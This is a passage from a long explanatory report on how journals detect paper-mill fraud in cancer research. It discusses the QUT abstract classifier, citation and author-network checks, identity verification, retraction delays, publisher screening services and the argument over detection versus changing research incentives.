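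The two counts are far apart, and they are not estimates of the same thing. One co-author's affiliation is enough to put a paper in the larger group, but it can't show whether the data are false or whether the other authors knew about the network. Checking affiliations is a good way to find papers to investigate, but it depends on the mill using a recognisable name, which future mills can avoid.

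Editors are part of the network too. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, 0.25% of editors handled 30.2% of the articles the journal later retracted, according to daily.dev's *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, a summary of the study by Richardson and colleagues. Editors who handle more papers will have more retractions by chance, so a fair check compares each editor's retractions with the number expected from their workload. If a journal retracts 1% of its papers, an editor who accepted 80 should have about 0.8 retractions. Twelve would be almost impossible by chance, but the cause might be carelessness rather than corruption.

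Richardson and colleagues also estimate that suspected mill papers double every 1.5 years, compared with 15 years for the literature as a whole. At that pace, suspected mill papers would increase about a hundredfold in ten years. To grow that fast, a mill needs many cooperative or careless editors, which LLMs don't provide.

Commercial tools turn signals of this kind into risk scores. The journal Oncotarget uses one called Argos, whose maker, Scitility, estimates that high-risk papers are about 79 times more likely to be retracted. That figure is hard to interpret without the retraction rate for other papers. If journals retracted one in 2,000 of those, they would retract about 4% of the high-risk ones. Some of the remaining 96% would be undetected fakes, but an editor couldn't tell how many from the score.

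Generative AI can write a false biography or a website for an invented laboratory, but it can't add ten years of past papers to databases that other people maintain. The main weakness of provenance checks is that a mill doesn't need to invent authors, because its customers are doctors and scientists with real careers.

### Citation patterns

References can help identify a paper mill's work because mills sell citations as well as papers. "Paper mills have the ability to insert citations into papers that they are selling," Cyril Labbé says in an article reproduced by NYU. Fabricated references are the easiest to check, but bought citations usually point to real papers, so looking up each title won't find them.

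The largest study of this in cancer research is the follow-up by Barnett and colleagues, which had appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by October 2026, according to Rediff. The team flagged 12.3% of papers in only 20 high-impact journals, so this figure does not update or correct the 9.87% for the whole cancer literature. The doubling of citations in the headline of 许's report is the upper end of the range the team found.

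In *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, 57% of citations came from flagged papers, according to 许. Barnett's team also calculated a two-year citation rate, which resembles an impact factor, and found that flagged papers may have raised it by 10% to 21% a year at the second journal. BMC, the Springer Nature company that publishes both journals, said it was reviewing the findings and declined to comment on the impact factors during the review.

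This method still depends on wording because it uses the classifier to identify suspect papers. An investigator could instead rank papers by their ratio of citations to readers, without using any text, and then check how many of the top-ranked papers have wrong sequences or duplicated images. For example, a paper with 60 citations and 600 readers would be odd if similar papers had 30 citations and 1,500 readers.

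Citations can also look unusual within a single paper. In *Analysis of Cancer Research Discussion Text and References*, Whamond, Barnett and Byrne compared 22 retracted mill papers with two groups of 50 other cancer papers, all from journals with high impact factors. The mill papers had slightly fewer references, with a median of 42 compared with 47 and 51. More of those references first appeared in the discussion, often in sentences that gave general background, as an introduction would.

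That would fit a mill that adds citations for its customers at the end of a finished manuscript, or a writer with no real results to discuss. Whamond and colleagues call the study exploratory, and 22 papers are too few to set a threshold. An LLM could easily move the references into the introduction and write a plausible sentence around each, so new papers may soon lack this feature.

Other methods work on whole journals. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) describes CIDRE, an algorithm that looks for groups of journals that exchange far more citations than expected, after allowing for the fact that journals in the same field naturally cite each other. CIDRE flags groups of journals, so an editor can't use it to identify which papers in them are fake.

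Some manipulation never appears in the paper. Publishers send each article's reference list to a central registry as a separate file, and citation databases use that file. Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) describes files containing references that are not in the article. Comparing the file with the article's own reference list reveals them. But a publisher can replace the file at any time, so the comparison has to be repeated after publication.

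LLMs can make a bought citation read naturally, but they don't change who cites whom. A mill could hide the pattern by spreading its citations over many unrelated papers and journals. That would take more work per customer and make it harder to raise one paper's citation count quickly, which is what the customer is paying for. The bigger drawback for editors is that a paper needs a year or two to collect citations, so most of these checks come too late to stop it from being published.

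### Identity checks

People can usually submit a paper with little more than a name and an email address. Nathaniel Gore of JMIR Publications told Dominy that selling authorship is low-risk because "identity is easy to fabricate and publishers don't share information across journals". Gore is developing opensci.id, a system that would add identity verification. United2Act, a joint initiative of publishers and institutions, is also working on a way to verify authors, reviewers and editors.

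The Scientist's *Fake authors, real citations* describes articles on several preprint servers that somebody had copied from real papers and credited to invented authors. The articles seem meant to raise other people's citation counts. Nobody knows who uploaded them, and the researchers who benefited most deny any involvement.

Identity verification would have stopped those preprints, or at least made them harder to post. It would also make it harder for a mill to pose as an independent reviewer of its own manuscript. LLMs make both frauds easier, since one person can now write as twenty different reviewers. Confirming who is behind an account has therefore become more valuable.

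Identity verification would do much less to stop paper mills from selling authorship, which is their central business. A hospital doctor who buys a first authorship is a real person with a real employer, and would pass. Verification would still link the purchased paper to someone the hospital can question. If publishers shared their submission records, it would also let them see when the same person had submitted papers on five unrelated cancers in one month.

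Some honest researchers would find it difficult to verify their identity, especially those who have no institutional email address or who work in countries where publishing under one's own name is dangerous. A journal could let them do so privately or through a colleague it already knows.

### What a forger must do

The table compares the checks by the work a forger has to do to pass each one.

| Check | What the forger must do | What the journal needs |
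|---|---|---|
| Gene sequences | Look up correct sequences in a public database | The full list of sequences, which some papers omit |
| Cell lines | Name a real line and copy its DNA profile | A report sent directly by the testing laboratory |
| Duplicated images | Generate a new image for every paper | Original image files and an archive that covers many publishers |
| Spectra and calculations | Add fresh noise and make the numbers agree | The instrument's own files |
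| Raw data | Invent a full set of files that fit together | The files, and outside confirmation of the key facts |
| Author networks | Find customers with suitable careers and keep them apart | Public records, plus submission records from other publishers |
| Citation patterns | Spread citations so widely that no cluster appears | Public citation data and readership figures, available only after publication |
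| Identity | Use the customer's real name | Verified identities |

AI helps most with the first five rows, where the forger has to produce a convincing file. Such files are getting cheaper to make, and a mill can test them before sending them. The author and citation checks are harder to pass because they detect practices that make the mill money. A mill earns more by using the same editors, selling to anyone who pays and having its papers cite each other, and each practice leaves a pattern in records that the mill doesn't control.

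Journals can already run Seek & Blastn on manuscripts that list their sequences, and look up cell lines and authors' earlier papers. Stronger versions of these checks need material that journals do not routinely collect, especially original instrument files and confirmation from outside the author team. Image and network checks also need publishers to share submissions with each other, because a mill can send each variation of a study to a different publisher.

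## How journals use the classifier and keep it up to date

Three journals from one major publisher are piloting the QUT classifier on new cancer manuscripts. The team does not appear to have published any results from the pilot, so outsiders cannot tell how useful the scores are to editors. The classifier needs examples of new fakes to stay accurate, and a journal typically takes about two years to retract a fake paper.

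### The pilot

The classifier runs inside the journals' online submission systems, and editors see its result before they send a manuscript to reviewers. Flagged manuscripts go through more checks with other tools. According to Scancar and colleagues, who don't name the journals or the publisher, a person always makes the final decision, and the journals reject a flagged manuscript only if the further checks find serious integrity problems.

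The team estimates that about 30% of flags are false, which is enough to justify that rule. At a single journal, the share could be much higher or lower, depending on how many of its submissions come from mills. The COPE and STM report found that between 2% and 46% of submissions were suspect, depending on the journal. With a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 96%, if 2% of a journal's submissions came from mills, the classifier would flag about 57 of every 1,000 manuscripts, and only 17 of those would be fakes. An editor there who rejected every flagged manuscript would mostly be rejecting honest authors. If 46% came from mills, the classifier would flag about 422, and 400 would be fakes.

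Combining tools helps because an honest paper is unlikely to fail two unrelated checks. Suppose 10% of a journal's submissions come from mills, so that a flag raises the probability that a manuscript came from a mill to about 71%. Chemistry World reports that around half of duplicate submissions, where authors send one manuscript to several journals, come from mills. A duplicate alone would then raise the probability from 10% to 50%, multiplying the odds by nine. If the two signals are independent, a flagged duplicate has odds of about 22 to 1, or a 96% chance of coming from a mill.

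Human review is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer has only the abstract and the score, because a formulaic abstract looks more suspicious to someone who knows the classifier flagged it. Journals could reduce this effect by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the score to check the images and gene sequences.

*How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills* describes a tougher follow-up. When the editor-in-chief realised that mills were targeting the journal, he stopped all accepted papers from going online until their authors supplied the original data, and required the same for papers still in peer review. This kept out 10 accepted papers and another 30 under review. In virtually all cases, the authors never replied, despite up to ten reminders. Their silence doesn't prove fraud, but an editor can withdraw a paper for missing data alone.

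The QUT team collected no data during the pilot phase covered by the BMJ article. To measure how often a flag is right, the journals would need to record what the further checks found for every flagged manuscript. They would also need to investigate a random sample of unflagged manuscripts to estimate how many fakes the classifier missed.

In January 2026, QUT said the team planned to extend the tool to other fields. The main work since then is the citation study, which used the same classifier on cancer papers. Its authors suggest that traces of citation manipulation could help with future screening, according to Rediff. A new manuscript has no citations yet, but an editor could check what share of its references are flagged, since flagged papers mostly cite other flagged papers.

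### Why the journals don't tell authors

The journals don't tell authors when the classifier flags a manuscript, because a mill could use that information to work out which templates to drop. A rejection alone could mean that the classifier recognised the wording, an editor noticed a duplicated image, or the reviewers found the study uninteresting.

This secrecy hurts honest authors, because a doctor whose manuscript is delayed by extra checks can't explain that the stock phrases came from a textbook or that a colleague helped with the English. If a journal requests raw data only from flagged authors, the request hints at the flag, and a mill with dozens of manuscripts at that journal could compare which ones prompted a request. The pharmacology journal avoided this by asking all authors for raw data, though that takes more staff time.

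### The case for and against a secret model

Scancar and colleagues have not released their code or trained model, to prevent people from using them to evade detection. A mill with the model could have an LLM reword a draft until its score fell below the threshold, which might take minutes. Without the model, the mill has to submit the manuscript and wait, and it learns very little from the journal's answer.

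Secrecy makes evasion harder but does not prevent it. The retracted papers come from a public database, anyone can download BERT, and the BMJ article describes how the team chose its controls. A competent programmer working for a mill could train a similar model and test drafts on it. The two models would not give identical scores, but wording that gets past one would often get past the other, because both would have been trained on nearly the same papers.

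The list of flagged papers is available from Adrian Barnett on reasonable request. The article gives no separate reason for keeping it off the internet, but there are two good ones. If specificity is 96%, the list includes about 98,000 genuine papers, and publishing it would put their authors under suspicion. It would also make the model easier to copy, because anyone with the list could sort 2.6 million abstracts into flagged and unflagged, which would be a much better training set than a few thousand retracted papers.

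Withholding the model prevents outsiders from properly checking the team's results. Haibe-Kains and co-authors (2020) argued for openness in a Nature response to a Google study of AI for breast cancer screening. They said that a written description can hide how complex a deep-learning model is, and that small details in the code can change the results. Likewise, if somebody rebuilt the QUT classifier and flagged 7% of cancer papers instead of 9.87%, nobody could tell whether the original team had made a mistake or the copy had used a different threshold.

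The comparison with breast cancer screening is limited because paper mills, unlike tumours, would change their templates to avoid detection if they could read the code. That is a good reason to keep the trained model private, but its accuracy still needs to be checked.

### Checking the model without publishing it

The critics of Google's study suggested several kinds of partial release, including the model's predictions and the data labels, according to VentureBeat's *Google’s breast cancer-predicting AI research is useless without transparency, critics say*. The QUT team could publish the scores for the 6,745 papers in its two tests. Outsiders could then count how many false alarms were Chinese or Taiwanese papers, the most important open question about the classifier's fairness. A mill would learn something from these scores, but far less than from the model.

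Supervised access would allow more thorough tests. Approved researchers would send abstracts to a server run by the team and get scores back, without receiving the model. A limit on requests would not keep mills out, because a test of LLM rewriting would need thousands of scores, while a mill might need only 20 to adjust one manuscript. The team would have to verify users' identities and record what they submitted.

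An independent auditor could instead run the model on papers the team had never seen, then publish only the error rates. The papers should include ordinary Chinese hospital studies with verified data, since the team's own tests had none. The publisher in the pilot would also benefit from an audit, since it otherwise has to rely on the developers' figures.

Researchers can test the classifier without access to the model by requesting the list of flagged papers. They could pick 200 flagged and 200 unflagged gene papers from the same journals, countries and years, remove the labels, and ask specialists to look for wrong sequences and duplicated images. If the specialists found far more problems in the flagged papers, that would be good evidence that the flags reflect more than style and subject. This would test whether flagged papers are more likely to have these problems, which matters most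 to editors, but it would not show why the model flagged any particular paper.

### How long new labels take

The team can update the classifier by adding newly confirmed mill papers to the training set and fine-tuning the model again. Fine-tuning is quick, but it takes a long time to confirm that a paper came from a mill. Several studies have measured the time from publication to retraction. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* covers microRNA biomarkers, a common subject of mill papers, and *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* covers brain and spinal cancers. Byrne and colleagues looked at 204 papers whose retraction notices pointed to a mill or a sale, and *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology* covers fake papers in one journal.

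| Retracted papers | Time from publication to retraction |
|---|---|
| 789 papers on microRNA biomarkers, retracted for any reason | Median 22 months, with the middle half between 10 and 39 months |
| Papers on brain and nervous system tumours | Median 26 months overall, 28 months for misconduct |
| 204 papers linked to a mill or a sale | Median publication year 2019, median retraction year 2021 |
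| Fake papers in one pharmacology journal | Between 1 and 6 years |

Only the last two rows are limited to suspected mill products, but all four show a typical delay of around two years. The text is older still, because the fakes in the pharmacology journal took an average of four months to go from submission to publication. Adding those four months to the microRNA median gives 26 months from when a mill submits a manuscript to when the QUT team can use it as a labelled example.

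These studies also make retraction look faster than it is, because they leave out fake papers that haven't been retracted yet. Most of those papers may never be retracted. Particle.news' *Paper-Mill Output Now Outpaces Retractions, Driving Publishers to AI Screening* reports that Richardson and colleagues expect corrective measures to reach only 15% to 25% of fraudulent papers. The number of these measures doubles every 3.5 years, far more slowly than the number of fraudulent papers.

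Retraining gives the classifier the least chance to learn the newest templates, because few of the papers that use them have been retracted yet. In the microRNA study, a quarter of the retractions came within about 10 months and three quarters within 39. If mill papers follow the same pattern and journals eventually retract 20% of them, the team would have labels for roughly 5% of the mill papers published 10 months ago and 15% of those published 39 months ago.

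Even 5% could provide enough examples. If mills publish 20,000 cancer papers a year, 5% would be 1,000, and the team trained the current model on 1,541. A more serious problem is that those 1,000 would not be typical, because they would be the fakes that journals found easiest to catch. Many would also come from whichever publisher had just carried out a mass retraction. A retrained model might detect papers from that publisher's mills very well and still miss papers from others.

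Some retractions come sooner. Springer Nature's *Research Integrity* page lists 1,462 retractions in 2025, of which 43% were for papers published after January 2024. The figures cover all fields and reasons, so they don't show how quickly the company retracts mill papers, but they suggest that a large publisher can now retract many bad papers in under two years.

### When missed fakes become examples of honest work

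An undetected fake could also enter the next training set as a control, which would do more damage than leaving it out. For example, a new stock phrase might appear in 10 labelled mill papers and in 15 undetected ones among the controls. The best score for that phrase, by the formula given earlier, is 10 / (10 + 15), or 0.4, so the phrase would count slightly in a paper's favour.

The team relied on control papers from elite journals and Nordic countries, which are unlikely to include undetected fakes. But that choice is also the main reason to doubt the classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary Chinese papers. Adding such papers to the controls would make the classifier fairer, but it would also let in more undetected fakes.

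That risk depends on how well the classifier is working. In the earlier scenario, 32% of Chinese cancer papers come from mills and the classifier wrongly flags 12% of the genuine ones. If the team chose new controls at random from the unflagged papers, about 7% of them would be fakes. If LLM rewriting had cut sensitivity to 60%, the share would be about 18%. As the classifier lost accuracy, the controls used to train its replacement would therefore include more fakes, unless people checked them by hand.

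The team could get labels faster from the integrity sleuths, who often post their suspicions years before a journal acts. Journals in the pilot could supply labels even sooner, because an editor may establish within weeks that a manuscript is fake. Journals never publish these manuscripts and so never retract them, which means their text won't reach the training set unless someone arranges to save it. The editor's finding would have to rest on evidence other than the classifier's score, such as invented ethics approval, so that the classifier isn't trained on its own predictions.

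### Other screening services

The QUT pilot is small compared with the systems publishers already run. The largest shared one is the STM Integrity Hub, which lets publishers check submissions with many tools at once, including ones from Clear Skies and PubPeer. *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024), a guest post in The Scholarly Kitchen, put the hub's volume at more than 20,000 submissions a month. Later figures are in STM (2025) and STM (2026).

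| STM Integrity Hub | May 2024 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers screened each month | more than 20,000 | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Publishers using it in their workflow | not given | more than 35 | more than 50 |
| Independent tools | not given | 15 | 20 |
| Submissions intercepted each month as suspected mill work | not given | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Screening grew by 60% between the last two dates, but the number of intercepted submissions did not change, so the share intercepted fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. Mills might be getting past the tools, or the newer members might attract fewer fakes. The June 2026 document also still gives September 2025 as the date of its data, so STM may simply not have updated the number of interceptions.

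Wiley announced a pilot of its own service, Papermill Detection, in March 2024 and thanked the publishers IEEE and Sage for helping to refine the checks, according to NISO's *Wiley Announces Pilot of AI-powered Papermill Detection Service* (2024). The Publication Plan's *The paper mill problem* (2024) reports that the service flagged 10% to 13% of submitted manuscripts as potential fakes in a test run. That rate is about 20 times the Hub's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Wiley's figure counts flags, which are the start of an investigation, while STM counts submissions that publishers intercepted.

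Other publishers and companies also look for several signs at once. Cactus Communications told Chemistry World that its tool for editors examines 25 elements of a paper. Springer Nature checks for duplicate submissions, irrelevant or retracted references and odd phrases, and has a person verify the decisions. The QUT classifier could add a signal specific to cancer research, but no published figure measures how many fakes it would catch that these systems miss. That number matters more to a publisher than the 87%, because a new tool that finds only the same fakes makes more work for no extra protection.

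Journals also need staff to follow up on flagged papers. Some publishers have integrity teams of more than 100 people, according to a press release from STM (2026) about a report it commissioned, but a small society journal might have one part-time editor to deal with every flag.

### When a rejected manuscript goes elsewhere

After a journal rejects a fake manuscript, the mill can send it to another. The cancer papers that the QUT team screened came from 11,632 journals, so a mill that can't publish in the three pilot journals has many others to try.

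Paper mills can get a manuscript past even good screening by submitting it to many journals. If ten journals each had an independent 87% chance of catching a manuscript, it would still have a 75% chance of getting past at least one. Using the same classifier everywhere would not solve this, because a manuscript it missed at one journal would get past it at all the others.

*Fake paper identification in the pool of withdrawn and rejected manuscripts* followed 2,056 manuscripts that *Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* had rejected or that their authors had withdrawn, and identified 952 resubmissions. Most of these are not suspicious, since honest authors also try another journal after a rejection. But a manual check found ten papers with similar content and different authors. In four of them, every author had changed, which is hard to explain unless somebody sold or stole the manuscript.

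Seven of the ten papers had almost the same text in both versions, so a simple text comparison would have matched them. The other three had paraphrased passages or completely different sections. All ten reused figures, so an image check could have caught the three with altered text. There were probably more than ten resubmitted fakes, because a mill that keeps the same customer doesn't need to change the authors.

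A journal needs access to other journals' submissions to make these comparisons. The Integrity Hub checks for duplicates across publishers and submission systems for its members. Kim Eggleton, who leads research integrity at IOP Publishing, calls the duplicate check "unique" in a testimonial published by STM. A publisher outside the Hub lacks this access, so mills have an obvious reason to prefer its journals.

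Publishers could also share the classifier's flags, but this would be riskier than sharing duplicates, which two journals can confirm by comparing the manuscripts. A flag is only a probability. If publishers shared a false flag on an honest doctor's paper, editors at several journals might distrust the paper because of a single error, and the doctor couldn't correct it without knowing about the flag. Publishers could avoid most of this harm by sharing only what the further checks confirmed, such as a stolen image, and telling the author about it.

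## What the study's authors and other commentators expect from AI

Scancar and colleagues want journals to use detectors like theirs, though they expect paper mills to adapt to them. Most of the experts who commented on the BMJ study also want AI screening. People discussing fraud detection in general express the strongest doubts, and some of them would rather change how universities and hospitals reward researchers.

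### The authors' forecast

Scancar and colleagues predict that mills will "react and innovate", because detection threatens their income. They add that generative AI might make fabricated text harder to distinguish from genuine text, which would make automated detection harder. They accept that this could become an arms race, but they consider inaction worse. In their view, the problem has already reached an unacceptable scale, and unchecked mills could compromise whole journals and publishers, as they did at Hindawi.

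Even if every mill changed its wording, the classifier could still help investigators search the papers of the past 20 years, which the mills can't rewrite. For newer papers, the team suggests updating it regularly and training it on all or part of the full text as well as the abstract.

In January 2026, Adrian Barnett told QUT that mills were most likely relying on boilerplate, which language models can detect. By September, he and a colleague had used AI to write a paper in half an hour with "a couple of prompts", according to *Fake papers, flawed research and AI* (Kovac, 2026). Barnett thought the paper was good enough to get published, though the article doesn't mention that they submitted it. The two statements are compatible because a mill can write with AI and still repeat itself, but it has less reason to reuse an old manuscript if a new one takes half an hour.

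Barnett also worries about researchers who don't use paper mills. He fears that most academics will use AI to "produce more rather than better", because they compete on output. He traced 135 published papers to three datasets on Kaggle, a website for sharing data, and cites them as an example of how fake but realistic-looking data damage trust in science. He blames journals and researchers who don't ask where data come from. A classifier trained on paper-mill templates might not flag any of these papers.

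### How far the spam-filter comparison goes

Barnett calls the tool a "scientific spam filter." The comparison fits the basic method, since both programs learn from known bad examples, but email filters work well partly because of conditions that journals lack.

Email providers get feedback quickly. Some users report a new kind of spam within minutes of receiving it, and a large provider can collect millions of reports. The QUT team had 2,202 retracted papers, and journals typically take about two years to retract a fake. Email users also move genuine messages out of the spam folder, which helps correct the filter's false alarms. The journals in the QUT pilot don't tell authors about a flag, so an honest author can't correct a mistaken flag.

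Mistakes in filtering email also usually do less harm than mistakes in screening manuscripts. Finding a newsletter in the spam folder takes a few seconds, and deleting a missed advert takes even less time. A false flag on a manuscript can delay a doctor's paper and make an editor suspicious of its author. A missed fake can stay in the literature for years, and other researchers may build on it.

Spam is also more common than fake research. If half of all email were spam, a filter with the error rates from the classifier's internal test would be right about 96% of the time when it flagged a message. If 10% of cancer papers come from mills, the classifier is right about 71% of the time when it flags a paper.

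Email filters can also use the sender's address and record, and they can detect when thousands of people receive the same message. The QUT classifier scores one abstract at a time, without using any information about who sent it. Publishers' shared screening systems are closer to email filters in this respect because they compare submissions across journals.

The QUT classifier has one advantage over email spam filters, which is that the team keeps the model private, so a mill can't test its drafts as easily. A spammer can open a free email account and send test messages to it until one reaches the inbox.

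Email providers and journals also have different incentives to filter well. An email provider that lets spam through annoys its customers, whereas a journal that charges authors for publication earns the same fee from a fake paper as from a real one, at least until someone exposes the fake.

### Reactions to the BMJ study

The BMJ published an editorial on the study in March 2026. Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina (2026), in *AI for detecting paper mill papers*, give four reasons why mill papers are hard to detect:

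- Mills spread their papers over many journals, and people usually examine them one at a time.
- Only a small number of specialised sleuths check papers after publication.
- Some journals may have little incentive to admit large-scale contamination, and editors have sometimes been involved.
- Many researchers don't know that the problem exists.

The QUT classifier helps most with the first of these, since it screened papers from more than 11,000 journals in the same way. It could also help sleuths decide where to look, but it can't make an unwilling journal investigate a paper.

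The editorial calls the study "timely and necessary", according to extracts posted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), who runs an online forum on health information. It is more cautious about the method, saying that large-scale detection "might be feasible". To change incentives, it proposes that journals display their retraction counts and rates next to their impact figures, and that researchers' online profiles clearly mark any retracted papers.

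Displaying retraction rates could make a journal that investigates fakes look worse than one that ignores them. Suppose two journals each publish 1,000 papers, including 50 fakes each. One investigates and retracts 40, so it displays a rate of 4%, while the other does nothing and displays 0%. For a fair comparison, journals would need to report how many complaints they received and how they resolved them. Marking retractions in researchers' profiles affects buyers more directly, because a promotion committee would see the mark, but it would still miss the many fakes that journals never retract.

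The oncologist Maurie Markman responded to the preprint in OncLive in October 2025. He accepts that a flag doesn't prove fraud but finds the scale of the results alarming. He thinks AI has greatly increased the opportunities for mills and will also be a critical part of the solution. He hopes that academics, publishers, regulators and patient advocates will develop and test such AI tools together.

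Markman also argues that open-access publishing, where authors often pay a fee so that anyone can read the paper for free, has unintentionally helped the mills. A mill can pay the fee more easily than an individual researcher or a struggling university because it can add the fee to its customer's bill. A high fee may therefore keep out more honest researchers than fraudsters.

*Paper mills in the scientific literature* (Grigorescu, 2026), an editorial in a Romanian medical journal, gives AI an even larger role. Grigorescu considers a journal credible if it has AI verification and reviewers known in the scientific world, whether or not it charges authors. He writes that paper mills' products also appear in Romania, especially because promotion there often depends on publications. His standard would be hard to meet in the fields that mills prefer, since few people know enough about a neglected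 gene to review a paper on it. But he also wants sponsors to fund free journals, which would end a journal's income from each paper it accepts.

### Comments on detection in general

Reese Richardson told Dominy that the contest between AI writers and AI detectors is "an unwinnable game altogether". He was referring to AI-text detectors, not the QUT classifier. Dominy explains that such detectors fall behind each new generation of writing tools unless developers keep updating them. Richardson would rather tackle the "publish or perish" incentives that lead researchers to cheat.

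To show how wrong such detectors can be, Dominy cites a 2024 report in *Forbes* that one of them rated the US Declaration of Independence as 98.51% AI-generated. The Declaration is an unusual case because it appears so often online that a language model can predict nearly every word, and detectors that rely on predictability would mistake it for machine writing. A new cancer abstract has not been repeated online in this way, so the example is weak evidence about how detectors treat scientists' writing.

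Richardson is not pessimistic about fighting fraud as a whole. He told Dominy that awareness, tools and institutional will are coming together for the first time. His own research has exposed networks of suspect papers.

Leslie McIntosh prefers to study the relationships between researchers, because an author's history is harder to forge than a text. She first noticed an increase in the sale of authorship in 2016, and then a sharp rise in 2020. Dominy attributes the growth partly to generative AI, but ChatGPT came out two years after that sharp rise. The timing supports McIntosh's approach, since the sale of authorship was already growing when people still wrote most of the papers.

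Barnett told Kovac that AI could reduce the bias towards high-status grant applicants because it "should be more interested in the idea, not where it comes from". Provenance checks examine where a paper comes from, so they could bring back some of the bias against unknown researchers that Barnett hopes AI will remove, unless editors use them only to decide what to verify.

Publishers make the practical case for detection. In Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit*, Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, says that a lot of detection work is going on but few people see it. The STM Integrity Hub intercepts about 1,000 suspect submissions a month, which benefits the journals that would have received them, but that figure does not measure how many fakes got through.

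*Reformation of science publishing*, also known as the Stockholm Declaration, supports automated detection but calls for independent, researcher-controlled non-profits to run it without money from for-profit publishers. It argues that a company has a conflict of interest when it polices the papers it earns money from. An independent body could publish error rates that a publisher might prefer to keep private, but it could screen new manuscripts only if publishers agreed to share them.

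### Checking a paper's logic

*Stop Detecting AI*, a personal post on a Springer Nature community website, goes further than Richardson and says "the detectors have already lost". It argues that stylistic traces of AI are disappearing as researchers use LLMs in their normal work, and that journals should check what a paper proves instead of who wrote it.

The post proposes that authors submit a "logic map" with each paper. Each claim would be a point on the map, and arrows would connect it to the evidence and inferences that support it. For the invented ZKT4 study, one arrow would run from the measurements of cell growth to the claim that the gene helps cancer cells grow, and a second would run from that claim to the claim that ZKT4 might be a treatment target. A reviewer could then see that the second step is much weaker, because a gene can affect cells in a dish without being a useful target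 in patients.

The post also recommends using an LLM as a hostile reviewer that looks for a paper's weakest point and suggests other explanations for the results. This could help with mass-produced analyses of public data, which use real data but often draw faulty inferences from them.

It would help much less with invented experiments. The post takes mathematics as its model, but a reader can check a mathematical proof from the text alone, while a laboratory paper only reports measurements made elsewhere. If a mill invents the growth measurements, the map can still be perfectly logical.

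According to the post, building a consistent network of claims will eventually take more effort than doing the research. That seems unlikely, because an LLM can draft a map for the ZKT4 study in minutes, while the experiments would take a real laboratory months.

The post's other test is whether a paper contains anything that a model couldn't have predicted from earlier literature. This would penalise honest researchers who repeat an experiment and get the expected result, and a mill could pass the test by inventing a surprising result.

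### Will mill papers keep a common pattern?

The team's plan to update the classifier assumes that future mill papers will still share some pattern in their text, while *Stop Detecting AI* assumes that any such pattern will disappear. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* describes a situation in between, at least for now, in which publishers keep the workings of their tools secret and regularly add features because mills learn to get around the best-known methods.

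Susan Scott, who edits a physics journal, told Kovac that her journal checks whether a paper's references include recent work, because LLMs often omit the latest studies. This check will probably catch fewer papers as more authors use LLMs with search tools, which can find those studies.

Comparing how often a classifier flags mill papers and genuine ones is one way to measure how distinguishable they are. In its internal test, the QUT classifier flagged 87% of mill papers and 4% of controls, a gap of 83 percentage points. If mill abstracts became statistically identical to genuine ones, any detector that used only abstracts would flag both at the same rate, even after retraining.

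A fall in the current classifier's sensitivity wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it might just mean that the mills had switched to a new pattern. To settle it, researchers would have to retrain the classifier on mill papers published since 2023 and identified by other means, such as reused images. The controls would need to cover the same subjects and include honest papers polished with LLMs. If the retrained classifier flagged mill papers at a much higher rate than controls, among papers it hadn't seen, the team's plan would be sound. If the two rates were nearly equal despite plenty of training examples, that would support the view that detectors of this kind no longer work.

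### Can higher costs stop the mills?

Screening doesn't have to catch every fake if it makes paper mills unprofitable. Whether it can do that depends on what a manuscript costs to produce, and LLMs have made the writing much cheaper.

Suppose a mill earns $5,000 whenever a journal accepts a paper, and nothing otherwise. That price is within the range of $1,000 to $25,000 given by *Fake publications in biomedical science*. The costs in this example are invented:

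| | Person writes the paper | LLM writes the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | $1,000 | $50 |
| Cost of submitting | $50 | $50 |
| Acceptance rate needed to break even | 1,050 / 5,000 = 21% | 100 / 5,000 = 2% |

If journals rejected nine in ten fake papers, the mill with human writers would lose money, while the mill with an LLM would make a good profit. Resubmitting each rejected manuscript to another journal would help both mills. But each rejection delays publication, and a customer with a promotion deadline may not be able to wait.

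Screening could also push mills to spend more on bribing editors, which LLMs don't make cheaper. *Fake publications in biomedical science* reports at least 12 cases in which mills bribed editors. The mills paid for each publication and offered to cite the editor's journal in their other papers. If bribery became the only reliable way to publish a fake, a mill's costs would rise considerably, but only if publishers also watched their editors.

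Even then, mills might raise their prices. A doctor whose promotion brings an extra $3,000 a year for 20 years would gain $60,000, so a $10,000 paper would still be worth buying. Higher prices would mainly deter customers who earn little or gain little from publishing.

Dated advertisements from paper mills could show who is right. If screening deters buyers, the price of guaranteed acceptance should rise and mills should sell fewer author positions. If prices rise but sales stay the same, customers are paying the higher price. Falling prices and rising sales would suggest that mills are getting past the screening easily. The price of writing alone wouldn't be a good guide, because LLMs should lower it whatever journals do.

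### Detection or incentives

The case for changing incentives is that a paper mill would have to close without customers, however well written its papers were. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* describes those customers as scientists under career pressure and points out that public money pays for many of the fake papers through institutional budgets, grants and publication fees. Supporters of the Slow Science movement want institutions to value the quality of research over the number of papers.

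Barnett and Grigorescu both want AI screening and see pressure to publish as part of the problem, so they disagree with Richardson mostly about where to put the effort. Detection can start at a single journal and can cover existing papers. Changing incentives would require decisions by thousands of hospitals, universities and ministries, and would leave existing fakes in the literature.

A hospital could judge most of its doctors on patient care rather than publication counts, and require research only from those with the time and training to do it. Switching to citation counts would do little good, because mills appear to sell citations too.

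Researchers could test Richardson's priority if some hospitals dropped their publication requirement for promotion and similar ones kept it. They could compare how often papers from each group contained wrong gene sequences or reused images. These checks would suit the comparison better than the QUT classifier, because a switch to LLM writing could reduce the number of papers it flags without any change in fraud. If these problems fell much more at the hospitals that dropped the requirement, the result would support Richardson's priority. Little difference would mean that buyers have other motives and that detection deserves more of the effort.

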